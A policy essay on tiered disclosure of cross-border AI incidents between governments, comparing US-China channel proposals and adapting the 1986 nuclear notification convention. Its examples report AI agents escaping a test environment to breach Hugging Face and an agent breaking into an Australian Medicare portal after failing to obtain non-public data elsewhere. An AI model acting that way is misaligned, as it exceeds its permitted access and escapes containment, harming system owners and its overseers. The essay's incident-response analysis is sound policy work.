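# Tiered disclosure of AI incidents between governments: who is told what, and when

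## Why one incident needs several notifications

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or nearly does. Some incidents cross borders. For example, an AI agent that a company runs in one country can break into a computer in another. The government that learns of such an incident first may send a notification to another government or an international body. Tiered disclosure means issuing that notification in several versions with different amounts of detail. A three-tier arrangement has a public summary, a government report for officials in other countries, and a technical annex for named and vetted experts only.

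Specialists do not agree on what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition and adopted a broad one that covers both harmful events and near misses. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, use a much narrower definition because they have in mind an emergency channel between two rivals. They count only discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. An agent that enters a foreign ministry's network and takes nothing of value would probably not qualify, though the ministry would want to know about it. The definition at the start of this section is broader than Karson and Koh's but narrower than Wei and Heim's. It excludes harms with no clear beginning, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a large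 population, because these need steady monitoring more than notification.

### How a notification differs from a company's report

Many governments first hear of an AI incident from the company involved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes such reporting as reactive and generally one-way. When an event meets defined criteria, the company tells a designated authority, usually because the law requires it.

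One government rarely has regulatory authority over another. The recipient of a notification cannot fine the sender or order it to hand over documents, and the sender can often choose to stay silent. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds regulatory and the channel they propose is voluntary. They would also limit the channel to factual, technical information and exclude accusations and intelligence.

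The two readers also want different information. A regulator wants to know whether the company took proper care and what it should change. A foreign government has to defend its own systems, and it also needs to know whether the incident was deliberate. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives the example of an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. The US military would want its Chinese counterpart to know that nobody had ordered the system's actions.

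A government can only pass on what it knows, and the law may not require companies to tell it much. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines how the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to a July 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All three states define a reportable incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth requires that the model deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The paper concludes that the laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach, and that a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary. A report with only those details would have given a government almost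 nothing to tell its neighbours.

Most of the incident reports that regulators receive need not be shared with other governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding which should be. Some events go straight to international coordination even if no one has been harmed yet: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a developer's loss of control. For other events, the main criteria are how severe the harm is, whether containing it takes more than one country, whether irreversible damage in one country has effects in another, and whether a near miss has revealed a failure that other systems share. When the criteria were applied to ten cases, AI-assisted espionage by a state called for full escalation, while an autonomous agent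 pursuing the wrong ends warranted only an alert, which can still justify sharing information under this scheme.

### The disclosure dilemma

Suppose the sender has decided to notify. It must then choose how much to put in, and the considerations pull in opposite directions.

The argument for including detail is that recipients can do little without it. In September 2026 OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, that one of its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal. The company disclosed the vulnerability, but according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government remained unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI went through the technical details with officials, twelve days after the first email. Part of that wait was ordinary office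 delay. But the written notice was not enough to resolve the uncertainty, even though it was more specific than many governments would want to be with each other.

Detail also makes a message believable. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson find two problems with governments removing the sensitive parts of a disclosure and releasing only the conclusions. The release often lacks the details people need to use it, and readers who cannot see the evidence will suspect manipulation because the sender nearly always has a stake in the outcome. A government has an obvious stake when it announces that its own country's AI company broke into a foreign network by accident.

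Sharing details can also do damage, for example by helping others repeat the harm. PHP2Shell, a flaw in the widely used web programming language PHP, shows this risk, although it was a software flaw and not an AI incident. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass attack activity began shortly after the fixes came out in October 2026. A fix is a kind of disclosure, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. But the first attempts came four days before the fixes, so some attackers already knew about the flaw, and silence would not have protected anyone from them.

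Detail can also reveal what a model can do. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a study of what government AI safety institutes should tell their foreign counterparts, Thurnherr (2025) points out that leaked test results could steer competitors towards lines of research they had not thought promising. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list the same worry among the reasons a leading state may refuse to cooperate with a rival, because the rival may gain more from the exchange than the leader.

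Finally, a detailed report can reveal someone's weaknesses. Thurnherr says an institute should not, by default, share detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies with an international network, because a leak would show thieves where those companies are vulnerable. Thurnherr adds that less detailed reports might be shareable, which is an early form of tiering. In a cross-border incident, the weakness may be the victim's, in which case the sender holds a secret about the recipient's own defences.

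Carnegie and Carson call this kind of bind a disclosure dilemma: sharing the information would serve a common goal, but spreading it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the sharer. Their cases concern governments with evidence about breaches of international rules, including evidence about their own conduct. These cases resemble accidents only loosely, but the same dilemma and exceptions apply. No dilemma arises if nobody can exploit the detail, if it is out of date, or if it will leak anyway. A restriction that made sense on the first day may therefore no longer make sense a month later.

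Secrecy has drawbacks even when the dilemma is real. Arnold and Llerena accept that hazardous information and trade secrets are legitimate concerns, but they note that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Telling only close allies is at best a partial answer because, as Carnegie and Carson observe, a state usually trusts far fewer governments with raw evidence than it needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to a body that can keep it confidential, check it, and announce its conclusions.

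### Symptom, impact and mechanism

Tiered disclosure can work because the facts a recipient needs are often not the ones that would do damage if disclosed. Symptoms are what an affected party can observe, such as unusual traffic or altered records. Impact is the harm that followed. The mechanism is how and why the AI system produced the symptoms.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia, as quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), covered mechanism, symptom and impact in a few sentences. The mechanism was that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, with no account or password. The symptom was a small test file the model had created on the server and read back, which an administrator can search for. On impact, the company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or deleted anything.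 The agent's conduct was a second mechanism, behind the technical one. Its task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from a different institution.

People can look for the test file without knowing how the model got in, which is what someone would need to know to copy the intrusion. A sender can therefore warn many parties about the symptoms while explaining the mechanism to only a few. The separation is imperfect, because the owner of the faulty server must learn enough about the mechanism to fix the flaw, and a skilled reader can sometimes infer the cause from the symptoms.

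### The three versions and what a designer controls

| Version | Reader | What the reader must judge | Content in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone, including people the incident may have harmed | Does this concern me, and should I do anything? | What happened in broad terms, known impact, advice |
| Government report | Contact points in other governments | Is our country affected, and how do we protect it? | Symptoms, impact, protective steps |
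| Technical annex | Named and vetted experts | Is the account of the cause right, and will the remedy work? | Evidence and mechanism |

A contact point is the office in each country, named in advance, that sends and receives notifications. The government report is the version most open to Carnegie and Carson's objection, since officials are expected to act on its conclusions without seeing the evidence. The annex is partly meant to meet that objection, because an expert whom the recipient trusts can read the evidence and tell the recipient's officials that it supports the report, without passing it on. If the recipient trusts none of the experts with access, its officials have only the sender's word that the report is right.

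Designers of such an arrangement can adjust the content, recipients and timing of each notification. The government report should include at least the minimum actionable content, meaning the least information that lets a recipient check whether it is affected and protect itself. It should include more only if the benefit justifies the added risk.

Who receives a notification is a separate choice, because information that is safe with ten readers can be dangerous with ten thousand. Bucknall and colleagues note that any protocol for incident reporting has to specify which information goes to whom. The originator, the government or organisation that issues the information, sets those limits in a handling marking, a label showing who may receive a document and pass it on. The best-known scheme in cybersecurity is the colour-coded Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an association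 of incident response teams.

Time matters because the facts of an incident emerge gradually. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume the investigation of causes is finished will produce premature and unreliable reports, or put unrealistic burdens on the people writing them. The Forum has an interest in making this argument because its members would have to meet such deadlines, but the point is sound. Arnold and Llerena, who want companies to disclose more, similarly suggest that when fast reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, a simple notice could come first and a thorough report later. Timed release applies this idea by setting deadlines or triggers for the originator to send more detail or lift a restriction. For instance, a description of a flaw may move from the annex to the public summary once the system's owner has fixed the flaw.

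Three documents take longer to write than one, and they can contradict each other. They also have to be written when the people who understand the incident are busiest containing it.

### An invented incident

The following case is invented, and the countries have letters for names.

A developer in State A finds that an AI agent in an internal training run has entered the systems of a public statistics agency in State B. The activity lasted 9 hours and used 40 accounts. Nobody knows the cause. The developer immediately tells State A's government, which marks hour 0. At hour 60, investigators find that the agent's activity also affected State C.

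At hour 0, State A knows some of the symptoms, very little about the impact and nothing about the mechanism. The symptoms are worth sending immediately, because State B can search its records for those 9 hours and those 40 accounts without waiting for an explanation. State B sees an intrusion that came from State A and may well take it for espionage. State A would like to reply that it was an accident, but it can't yet, because the cause is unknown and an outsider might have taken control of the agent. It can report what it has found so far and when it expects to know more. The developer has reason to withhold anything that reveals how capable an unreleased model is, and State B has reason to keep its agency's weak points from circulating.

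Until hour 60, no one has grounds to list State C as a recipient, so a notification addressed to State B alone leaves State C unwarned for two and a half days. A bare description of the symptoms, sent to more contact points at the start, might have let State C find the activity itself. By hour 60, some of what State A knows may have come from State B's records. State B would then be the originator of that information, and State A would need its consent before passing it to State C.

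## Proposals and official channels so far

Most of the main proposals for telling other governments about AI incidents deal with confidential exchanges between the United States and China alone. None of them specifies a public summary, a government report and a technical annex. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have said little publicly about how it will work.

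### From company reports to government channels

Early work on the subject was about companies. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the developers of the most advanced systems hold safety-critical information that others lack. They proposed that developers report it to people in government, industry and civil society. The aim was to help developers manage risks and policymakers write better rules, but a foreign government that has to search its own records immediately needs more specific information.

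The Frontier Model Forum has since distinguished between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is a continuing exchange about threats and weaknesses, whether or not an incident has occurred. The Forum's member companies have agreed to share information with each other in this way. Reporting takes place after an incident, and response means containing the harm and repairing the damage.

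In the invented case from the previous section, State A and State B would be sharing information if their experts compared ways of testing agents at a yearly meeting. State A's message at hour 0 would be a report, called a notification here, and closing the 40 accounts would count as response. Tiered disclosure is mainly about the notification, but it depends on the other two activities. Experts who have never met are unlikely to trust each other with a technical annex, and a notification is of little use if it does not help the recipient respond.

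### A dedicated channel for emergencies

Karson and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), have made the most developed proposal for a channel. They published their recommendations in 2026 as a preview of a longer report and call them provisional.

Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China did not use it during the visit of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to Taiwan in 2022, or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Nobody on these lines has the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and the two governments share no definitions or procedures for handling one.

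Karson and Koh would put the new channel in civilian hands, since they expect military institutions to be more exposed to political shocks. On the US side, the State Department could lead. It already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models and oversees their security assessments before release. Pairing diplomats with an AI agency in each country is meant to let a message reach someone who understands it without first going up the political chain.

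Civilian staff do not solve the problem of unanswered calls, which in 1999 and 2001 was not caused by the phone being in the wrong office. A better safeguard in the proposal is for the two sides to exchange messages regularly when there is no emergency, so that staff know their counterparts and can find faults in the link before a crisis. But a government that wants to signal displeasure could suspend these routine exchanges too, as China did with several military dialogues after the Pelosi visit.

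The proposal covers incidents such as malfunctions, misuse by non-state actors, theft of models by third parties, and loss of control. It would be limited to technical facts, excluding wider disputes over AI policy and questions of who was responsible. Clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to a state would go through other mechanisms.

But excluding attribution is hard to apply in the first hours. At hour 0 in the invented case, neither government can say whether the intrusion was an accident. If both sides must agree that an incident is not hostile before they use the channel, they will not use it when it would help most. A workable rule would let either side report symptoms while responsibility is still unclear, and would also let it describe its own conduct. In Ruhl's example of a malfunctioning system in the South China Sea, the US military would most want to tell China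 "We did not order this", which is a statement about responsibility.

Karson and Koh propose a "three-tier framework" whose tiers govern when the two governments use the channel and how it operates in each case, not who is told what. The post does not list the tiers. An arrangement could have both kinds of tier. For example, a fast-spreading attack might require a government report at once and an annex days later, while a near miss that revealed a shared weakness might require an annex for experts but no urgent message.

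The post sets no deadline in hours either, although slow procedures are one of its main criticisms of existing lines. It points to existing work that could inform a standard message template, including a common reporting framework from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the AI Incident Database (a public collection of cases).

China may want something in return for joining a voluntary scheme. Karson and Koh acknowledge that it has sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms, but they argue that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it about equally. They see signs of this in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the Trump administration's view of the risks, which appears to have changed because of the release of Anthropic's Mythos model to a limited group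 of users. This is a reasonable argument that both might set up a channel. It's a weaker argument that either would use it, because the government that has to send a message is the one whose company has just had an embarrassing failure.

### A report within 48 hours

A short student proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, is more exact about triggers, timing and content. Under it, each government would report a serious incident caused by an AI system within 48 hours, through existing secure national contact points. Any one of these outcomes would be enough:

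- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses above $200,000;
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or disruption of it for over an hour.

The report would contain a model card (a standard description of an AI model), the nature of the failure, whether the incident is contained, a summary of the impact, and follow-up measures. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The scheme would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, so governments would have less to fear from reporting.

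An official can apply fixed triggers at night without calling a minister, but these three set inconsistent thresholds for severity. An incident that kills one person does not meet the first criterion, while a software fault that costs a mid-sized company $250,000 meets the second. The losses criterion could produce a steady flow of reports about minor incidents, whereas Karson and Koh have urgent, large-scale events in mind. All three triggers also require actual harm or disruption, or at least a breach, so they exclude most near misses. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and a portal for statistics may not be critical infrastructure.

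The 48 hours run from the incident, not from its discovery. If a developer first notices an agent's activity a week after it ended, the deadline has already passed. Starting the clock when the government learns of the incident would avoid this. Even then, a single report at 48 hours would miss later findings, and the proposal has no provision for a second report. In the invented case, investigators connect the activity to State C at hour 60.

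The choice of fields is a more serious weakness. The report has a field for the nature of the failure, meaning its mechanism, but none for symptoms. The sender would therefore have to report what it is least likely to know within two days and has most reason to protect, while the recipient might not learn what to look for in its own systems. The proposal includes response plans and corrections to how a model is deployed, but these follow-up measures seem to be mostly for the developer. State B would learn that a model in State A had failed and that the developer had contained it and was making changes, but it might still not know which 40 accounts to check.

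Adding fields for symptoms and for protective steps the recipient could take would fix most of this. The model card is a separate problem when a model is still in training, because the card may not exist or may reveal abilities that the developer has kept from competitors. For a released model, the developer has usually published the card, so a link is enough.

Rival developers might well sit on the working group. They could judge whether an account of a failure makes technical sense, which is the job of the annex's readers in a three-tier arrangement. But *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* has only one version of the report, so officials and these developers would read the same text. A government that expects this will write less. Separate versions would let the government tell officials about the symptoms quickly and give reviewers more detail once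 both sides had agreed on the reviewers.

### Talks before an incident

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, would instead begin with regular meetings and let notification rules develop from them. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren think this precedent suggests that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit.

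Through their dialogue, the two countries would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, establish notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the countries would introduce the parts in phases. Unlike Karson and Koh's civilian channel, this structure would also include the military side, with existing defence channels handling incidents involving military AI in the physical world.

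This arrangement would mostly set up a process for writing notification rules, leaving the two governments to settle in the talks who receives what and by when. Two of its functions still matter for tiered disclosure. Shared definitions would make it less likely that one side sends an alert the other does not recognise as one. A review after the incident would let the sender explain the mechanism to a smaller group, weeks after the urgent message about symptoms, and could also correct the first account. The 48-hour scheme has no provision for such corrections, unless the working group takes on the job.

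MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, propose an even more modest dialogue. Specialists from US and Chinese government agencies would meet often and describe how they test models before release, try to break them, and reduce the risks they find. They would start with a short list of risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could seriously damage critical infrastructure. The dialogue would not be a negotiation, and neither side would do anything in return for the other's actions. It would not cover export controls, limits on open-source models, or Chinese access to American models.

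This plan hardly mentions incidents. At most, it suggests that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings about an extraordinary or urgent development. For the next phase of the talks, MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and stolen models. They think red lines can come only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust.

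The US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 offer some evidence for caution. The US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into political and trade complaints. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that each delegation needs both senior officials and people with real technical knowledge. Handling an incident notification also requires both. If an American engineer writes a precise account of a compromised agent and a Chinese diplomat with no technical support reads it, the diplomat may understand only that an American system attacked something.

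But the argument that trust must come first applies better to red lines than to warnings. A red line restricts what a government may do, so each side has to trust the other to observe it. A warning about symptoms requires much less trust, because State B can confirm part of it by finding the activity in its own records. Trust matters more for claims that State B can't check, such as that the intrusion was an accident. It therefore makes sense to begin with symptoms while the experts are still getting to know each other, and to exchange annexes later. Karson and Koh give another reason not to wait. They admit that neither country has good systems for collecting incident reports from its own companies, but they expect the risks to grow faster than those systems mature.

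### What the United States and China have agreed

The Brookings advice is now partly out of date. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin a dialogue on AI. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls. Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a recent round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

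The United States and China agreed on a channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching announcements from the two governments. Both mention a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing expected it "in November 2026". These differences need not cause trouble, but the quoted passages do not define an incident, and since the two governments use different names for the technology, they should at least check that they mean the same events.

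On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It also reported that Bessent thought each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

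That description would make the country of the model's developer the sender. But the victim will often see the first symptoms, perhaps before the developer knows anything. Many Chinese developers also release their models for anyone to download, so the Chinese government may have no way of knowing that someone in a third country is misusing one. A channel for warnings should therefore carry questions too, so that a foreign ministry that finds an unfamiliar agent in its network can ask whether the country at the other end recognises it.

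Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for better communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as one area for more cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel.

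The following day, Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), which gave no details of the rules. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent described an agreement that a human must be involved before any major military operation. This is a principle about conduct and does not specify whom an official should contact when an AI agent escapes, or how much to disclose.

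None of these accounts makes clear whether the dialogue held its own November session, separate from the leaders' meeting. They also report no decision on thresholds, staffing or the content of an alert. Officials may have agreed to the channel on paper, or they may still be negotiating it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The choice of ministries already departs from the proposals. Karson and Koh suggested diplomats backed by AI specialists, but the US Treasury has led for Washington, and the first session took place inside trade consultations. This gives the talks senior attention and a regular timetable. It also puts them next to the subjects on which the two countries bargain hardest, although Karson and Koh, like MacCarthy and Schonander, wanted to keep AI safety out of bargaining.

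So far the separation seems to have held. The US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on advanced chips on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, but the two leaders still met and talked about AI. That is encouraging, though it tested summit diplomacy rather than an alert channel. A harder test would come if the US suspected Chinese involvement in an incident. After the summit, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Karson and Koh's rule would exclude such an attack if the US attributed it to the Chinese state, even though US officials might want to raise that incident more than any other.

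### Countries outside the US-China channel

A channel between two countries leaves out everyone else. Karson and Koh defend this limit by arguing that the US and China lead in advanced AI and that a small group is easier to coordinate, and they would leave room for more participants later. Such a channel is a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings between rivals, but it would not have helped Australia in the Medicare breach. In the invented case, State C would get no warning unless one of the two governments chose to contact it another way.

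The student proposal suggests that an international institute for AI security could eventually coordinate the reports. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the bilateral talks growing into a network of specialists from many governments, with no regulatory powers. More governments would then receive reports, but it would be harder to decide how much detail to include. China might tell the US something about a flaw in a Chinese model that it would not tell thirty governments. Preparing several versions of a notification is therefore more useful in a large group than between two governments.

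Two governments have started to look beyond the bilateral channel. Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary reporting pilot in October 2026. Smaller countries have a clear interest in such a pilot because they use models from both American and Chinese developers but take no part in talks between the two countries. A pilot could also test a reporting form with officials before anyone has to rely on it.

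Britain has started from general principles. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. A commitment to disclose incidents would give other countries grounds to complain when a government failed to report one. But if the commitment is only general, a government could decide that a sentence in a press release satisfies it. To be useful in an emergency, the commitment would need at least a list of contact points and agreement on the minimum a disclosure must contain.

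### The designs compared

The table shows what each design for the US and China would give its recipients. "Not fixed" means that the description given by the proposal's authors or the two governments leaves the point open.

| Design | Who receives it | What they receive | How fast | What stays out | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | Civilian agencies, with technical staff | Factual, technical incident information | Fast, but no number of hours | Attribution, intelligence, policy disputes | Government report |
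| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | National contact points; a joint group of developers | Model card, nature of failure, containment, impact, follow-up | Within 48 hours of the incident | Not fixed, but the whole report is confidential | Government report mixed with an annex |
| Godek and Elmgren | A coordinating group and specialist subgroups | Routine information, notifications, reviews after incidents | Not fixed; the dialogue would set procedures | Not fixed | Annex, through later review |
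| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical experts and senior officials | Methods for testing models and reducing risks | Regular meetings, perhaps urgent contact between them | Export controls, open-source limits, access to models | None; mainly sharing between incidents |
| US-China agreement of September 2026 | Not fixed | Alerts about serious incidents | "Prompt", in Bessent's description | Not fixed | Not fixed |

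A three-tier arrangement has to be assembled from these designs and from work on other subjects. The student proposal supplies contact points and most of a form for the government report, but the form still needs the two extra fields for symptoms and protective steps. The government report should also follow Karson and Koh's rule against accusations, with an exception for what a sender says about its own conduct. The annex's readers could come from the subgroups that Godek and Elmgren describe. The idea of giving foreign counterparts a less detailed version of a sensitive report comes from Thurnherr's study of AI safety institutes, and the handling markings come from cybersecurity.

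The public summary has the least support in these designs. Kolt and colleagues wanted civil society among the recipients of company reports, but the plans for a US-China channel concentrate on officials and experts, and the student proposal would keep its reports confidential. Confidentiality makes sense because a government may admit more if it knows its words will not appear in the news. But the public may still learn of a serious incident from the company, the victim or a leak. If the two governments have not agreed on what to say publicly, each will have to improvise a statement while the other watches.

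## Writing the government report: the least a recipient needs in order to act

The officials who receive a government report have to decide whether to search their country's systems, what to switch off and whom to warn. They may be working at night with no AI specialist available. A report containing everything the sender knows would slow them down and could expose harmful details. The sender therefore needs a quick way to decide whether each piece of information belongs in the report.

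### A sorting test

Four questions are enough for most items:

- Would the recipient act differently with this information?
- Could it help someone repeat the harm?
- Does it reveal what a model can do, or where someone's defences are weak?
- Will it soon be out of date?

The sender should first ask whether an item would change what the recipient does. If it wouldn't, the sender should leave it out of the government report, even if it is harmless to disclose, because every extra line takes time to read and translate.

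The second and third questions are about risk. If an item is useful but risky, the sender should first try to reword it to keep only the useful part. For example, the sender can write "Take the public query page offline" to protect a server without explaining how an agent broke into it. If no rewording works, the sender should put the item in the technical annex or send it directly to the one organisation that needs it.

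The fourth question mostly affects which items to send first. A list of accounts that an agent is using may be worthless by tomorrow, so it should go first, marked with the time it was written. An item that was risky to share can also become safe over time, such as details of a software flaw that everyone has since repaired.

The table applies the test to an intrusion by an AI agent. The answers would differ for a stolen model or a failure in a medical device.

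| Item | Would the recipient act differently? | Could it help repeat the harm? | Does it reveal capability or weakness? | Soon out of date? | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of the activity | Yes, it limits the search | No | No | No | Government report; date only in the public summary |
| Signs to search for, such as accounts and network addresses | Yes | Rarely | A little | Yes, if the agent is still active | Government report |
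| Name of the affected system | Yes, for its owner | Yes, until repaired | Yes, the victim's weakness | After repair | Government report to the affected country; only the type of system for others |
| Known harm | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes | Government report and public summary |
| Whether the activity has stopped | Yes | No | No | Yes | Government report and public summary |
| Protective steps | Yes | Sometimes, if a step points to the flaw | Sometimes | After repair | Government report; steps for individuals in the public summary |
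| What the sender does not know | Yes, it stops false reassurance | No | A little | Yes | Government report; main gaps in the public summary |
| Whether the sender's government ordered the activity | Yes, it affects the diplomatic and military response | No | No | No | Government report |
| Developer's name | Sometimes, if the recipient uses its products | No | No, though it may embarrass | No | Government report; usually the public summary |
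| Model name and version | Only if the recipient runs the model | Rarely | Yes, if unreleased | No | Government report if released; otherwise annex |
| Suspected cause, in a sentence | Sometimes | A little | Sometimes | Yes | Government report, if it changes a protective step |
| How the agent got in, step by step | Only the system's owner and technical reviewers | Yes | Yes | After repair | Annex, and directly to the owner |
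| Full record of the agent's actions | Not in the first days | Yes | Yes | No | Annex |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Slowly | Annex, or withheld |

The test is weak because the sender must guess what the recipient would do with an item, although the recipient knows its own systems better. State A may think the name of a software library is useless to State B, not knowing that State B's tax office runs the same library. Governments can reduce the guesswork by agreeing on a list of items in advance and by letting recipients ask for more.

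The other weakness is that the developer usually answers the third question. After an embarrassing failure, a company may claim that almost every detail reveals something about its model. An official should make the final decision about what to include, and a developer who objects to an item should have to name the specific harm that including it would cause.

### The list in the nuclear accident convention

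Governments agreed on a list of this kind for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. Under the treaty, available as an unofficial copy in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a country where an accident happens must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that are or may be affected that it has happened, what kind of accident it is, when it occurred and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send the information that would help those countries limit the radiological consequences.

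The duties can begin before any harm has crossed a border. An accident triggers them if a release of radioactive material is likely and could reach another country in amounts that matter for safety. By contrast, the 48-hour proposal for the United States and China would apply only after deaths, losses or a serious breach.

Article 5 lists what the second message must contain. Most of its eight items have a close equivalent in an AI incident.

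| Item in Article 5(1) | What the Convention requires | Equivalent in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident | Hours of the activity, type of event, and whose systems it affected |
| (b) | Facility or activity involved | The developer or operator, and whether the AI system was in training, testing or public use |
| (c) | Assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop | Suspected cause, and whether more harm is likely |
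| (d) | General characteristics of the release, such as its quantity, composition and height | Signs to search for, and the scale of the activity |
| (e) | Present and forecast weather and water conditions | Whatever affects where the harm could go next, such as shared software or stolen passwords |
| (f) | Results of environmental monitoring | Findings from searches of computer records, including searches that found nothing |
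| (g) | Protective measures taken or planned outside the site | Steps the sender and others have taken or planned beyond the developer's own systems |
| (h) | Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Whether the agent or its copies could still be running, and what they may do |

Item (e) is the easiest to forget when writing about an AI incident. Unlike a radioactive cloud, which travels with the wind, an agent with stolen passwords can reach any system that accepts them. If State A knows that the agent collected passwords for a data service that several countries use, State C can judge its own danger better from that fact than from any description of the damage in State B.

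Item (c) covers the cause, even if it is only "assumed", but limits it to what is relevant to the release across the border. It therefore seems to be only a limited precedent for disclosing the mechanism. A neighbour needs to know that a reactor is still on fire and will release more material tomorrow, but needs the operator's training records less urgently. The same limit would work for AI incidents. The government report should explain only as much of the cause as affects the recipient's next steps.

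The sender has to provide only the data "then available" to it, so it can't hold back a report because some items are blank. Article 5(2) requires it to add relevant information at appropriate intervals, including when the emergency has ended or is likely to end. A recipient that has shut down a public service as a precaution needs that last update to know when to restart it. Under Article 6, an affected country can also ask for further information, and the sender must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable. These requests partly make up for the sender's poor knowledge of the recipient's systems.

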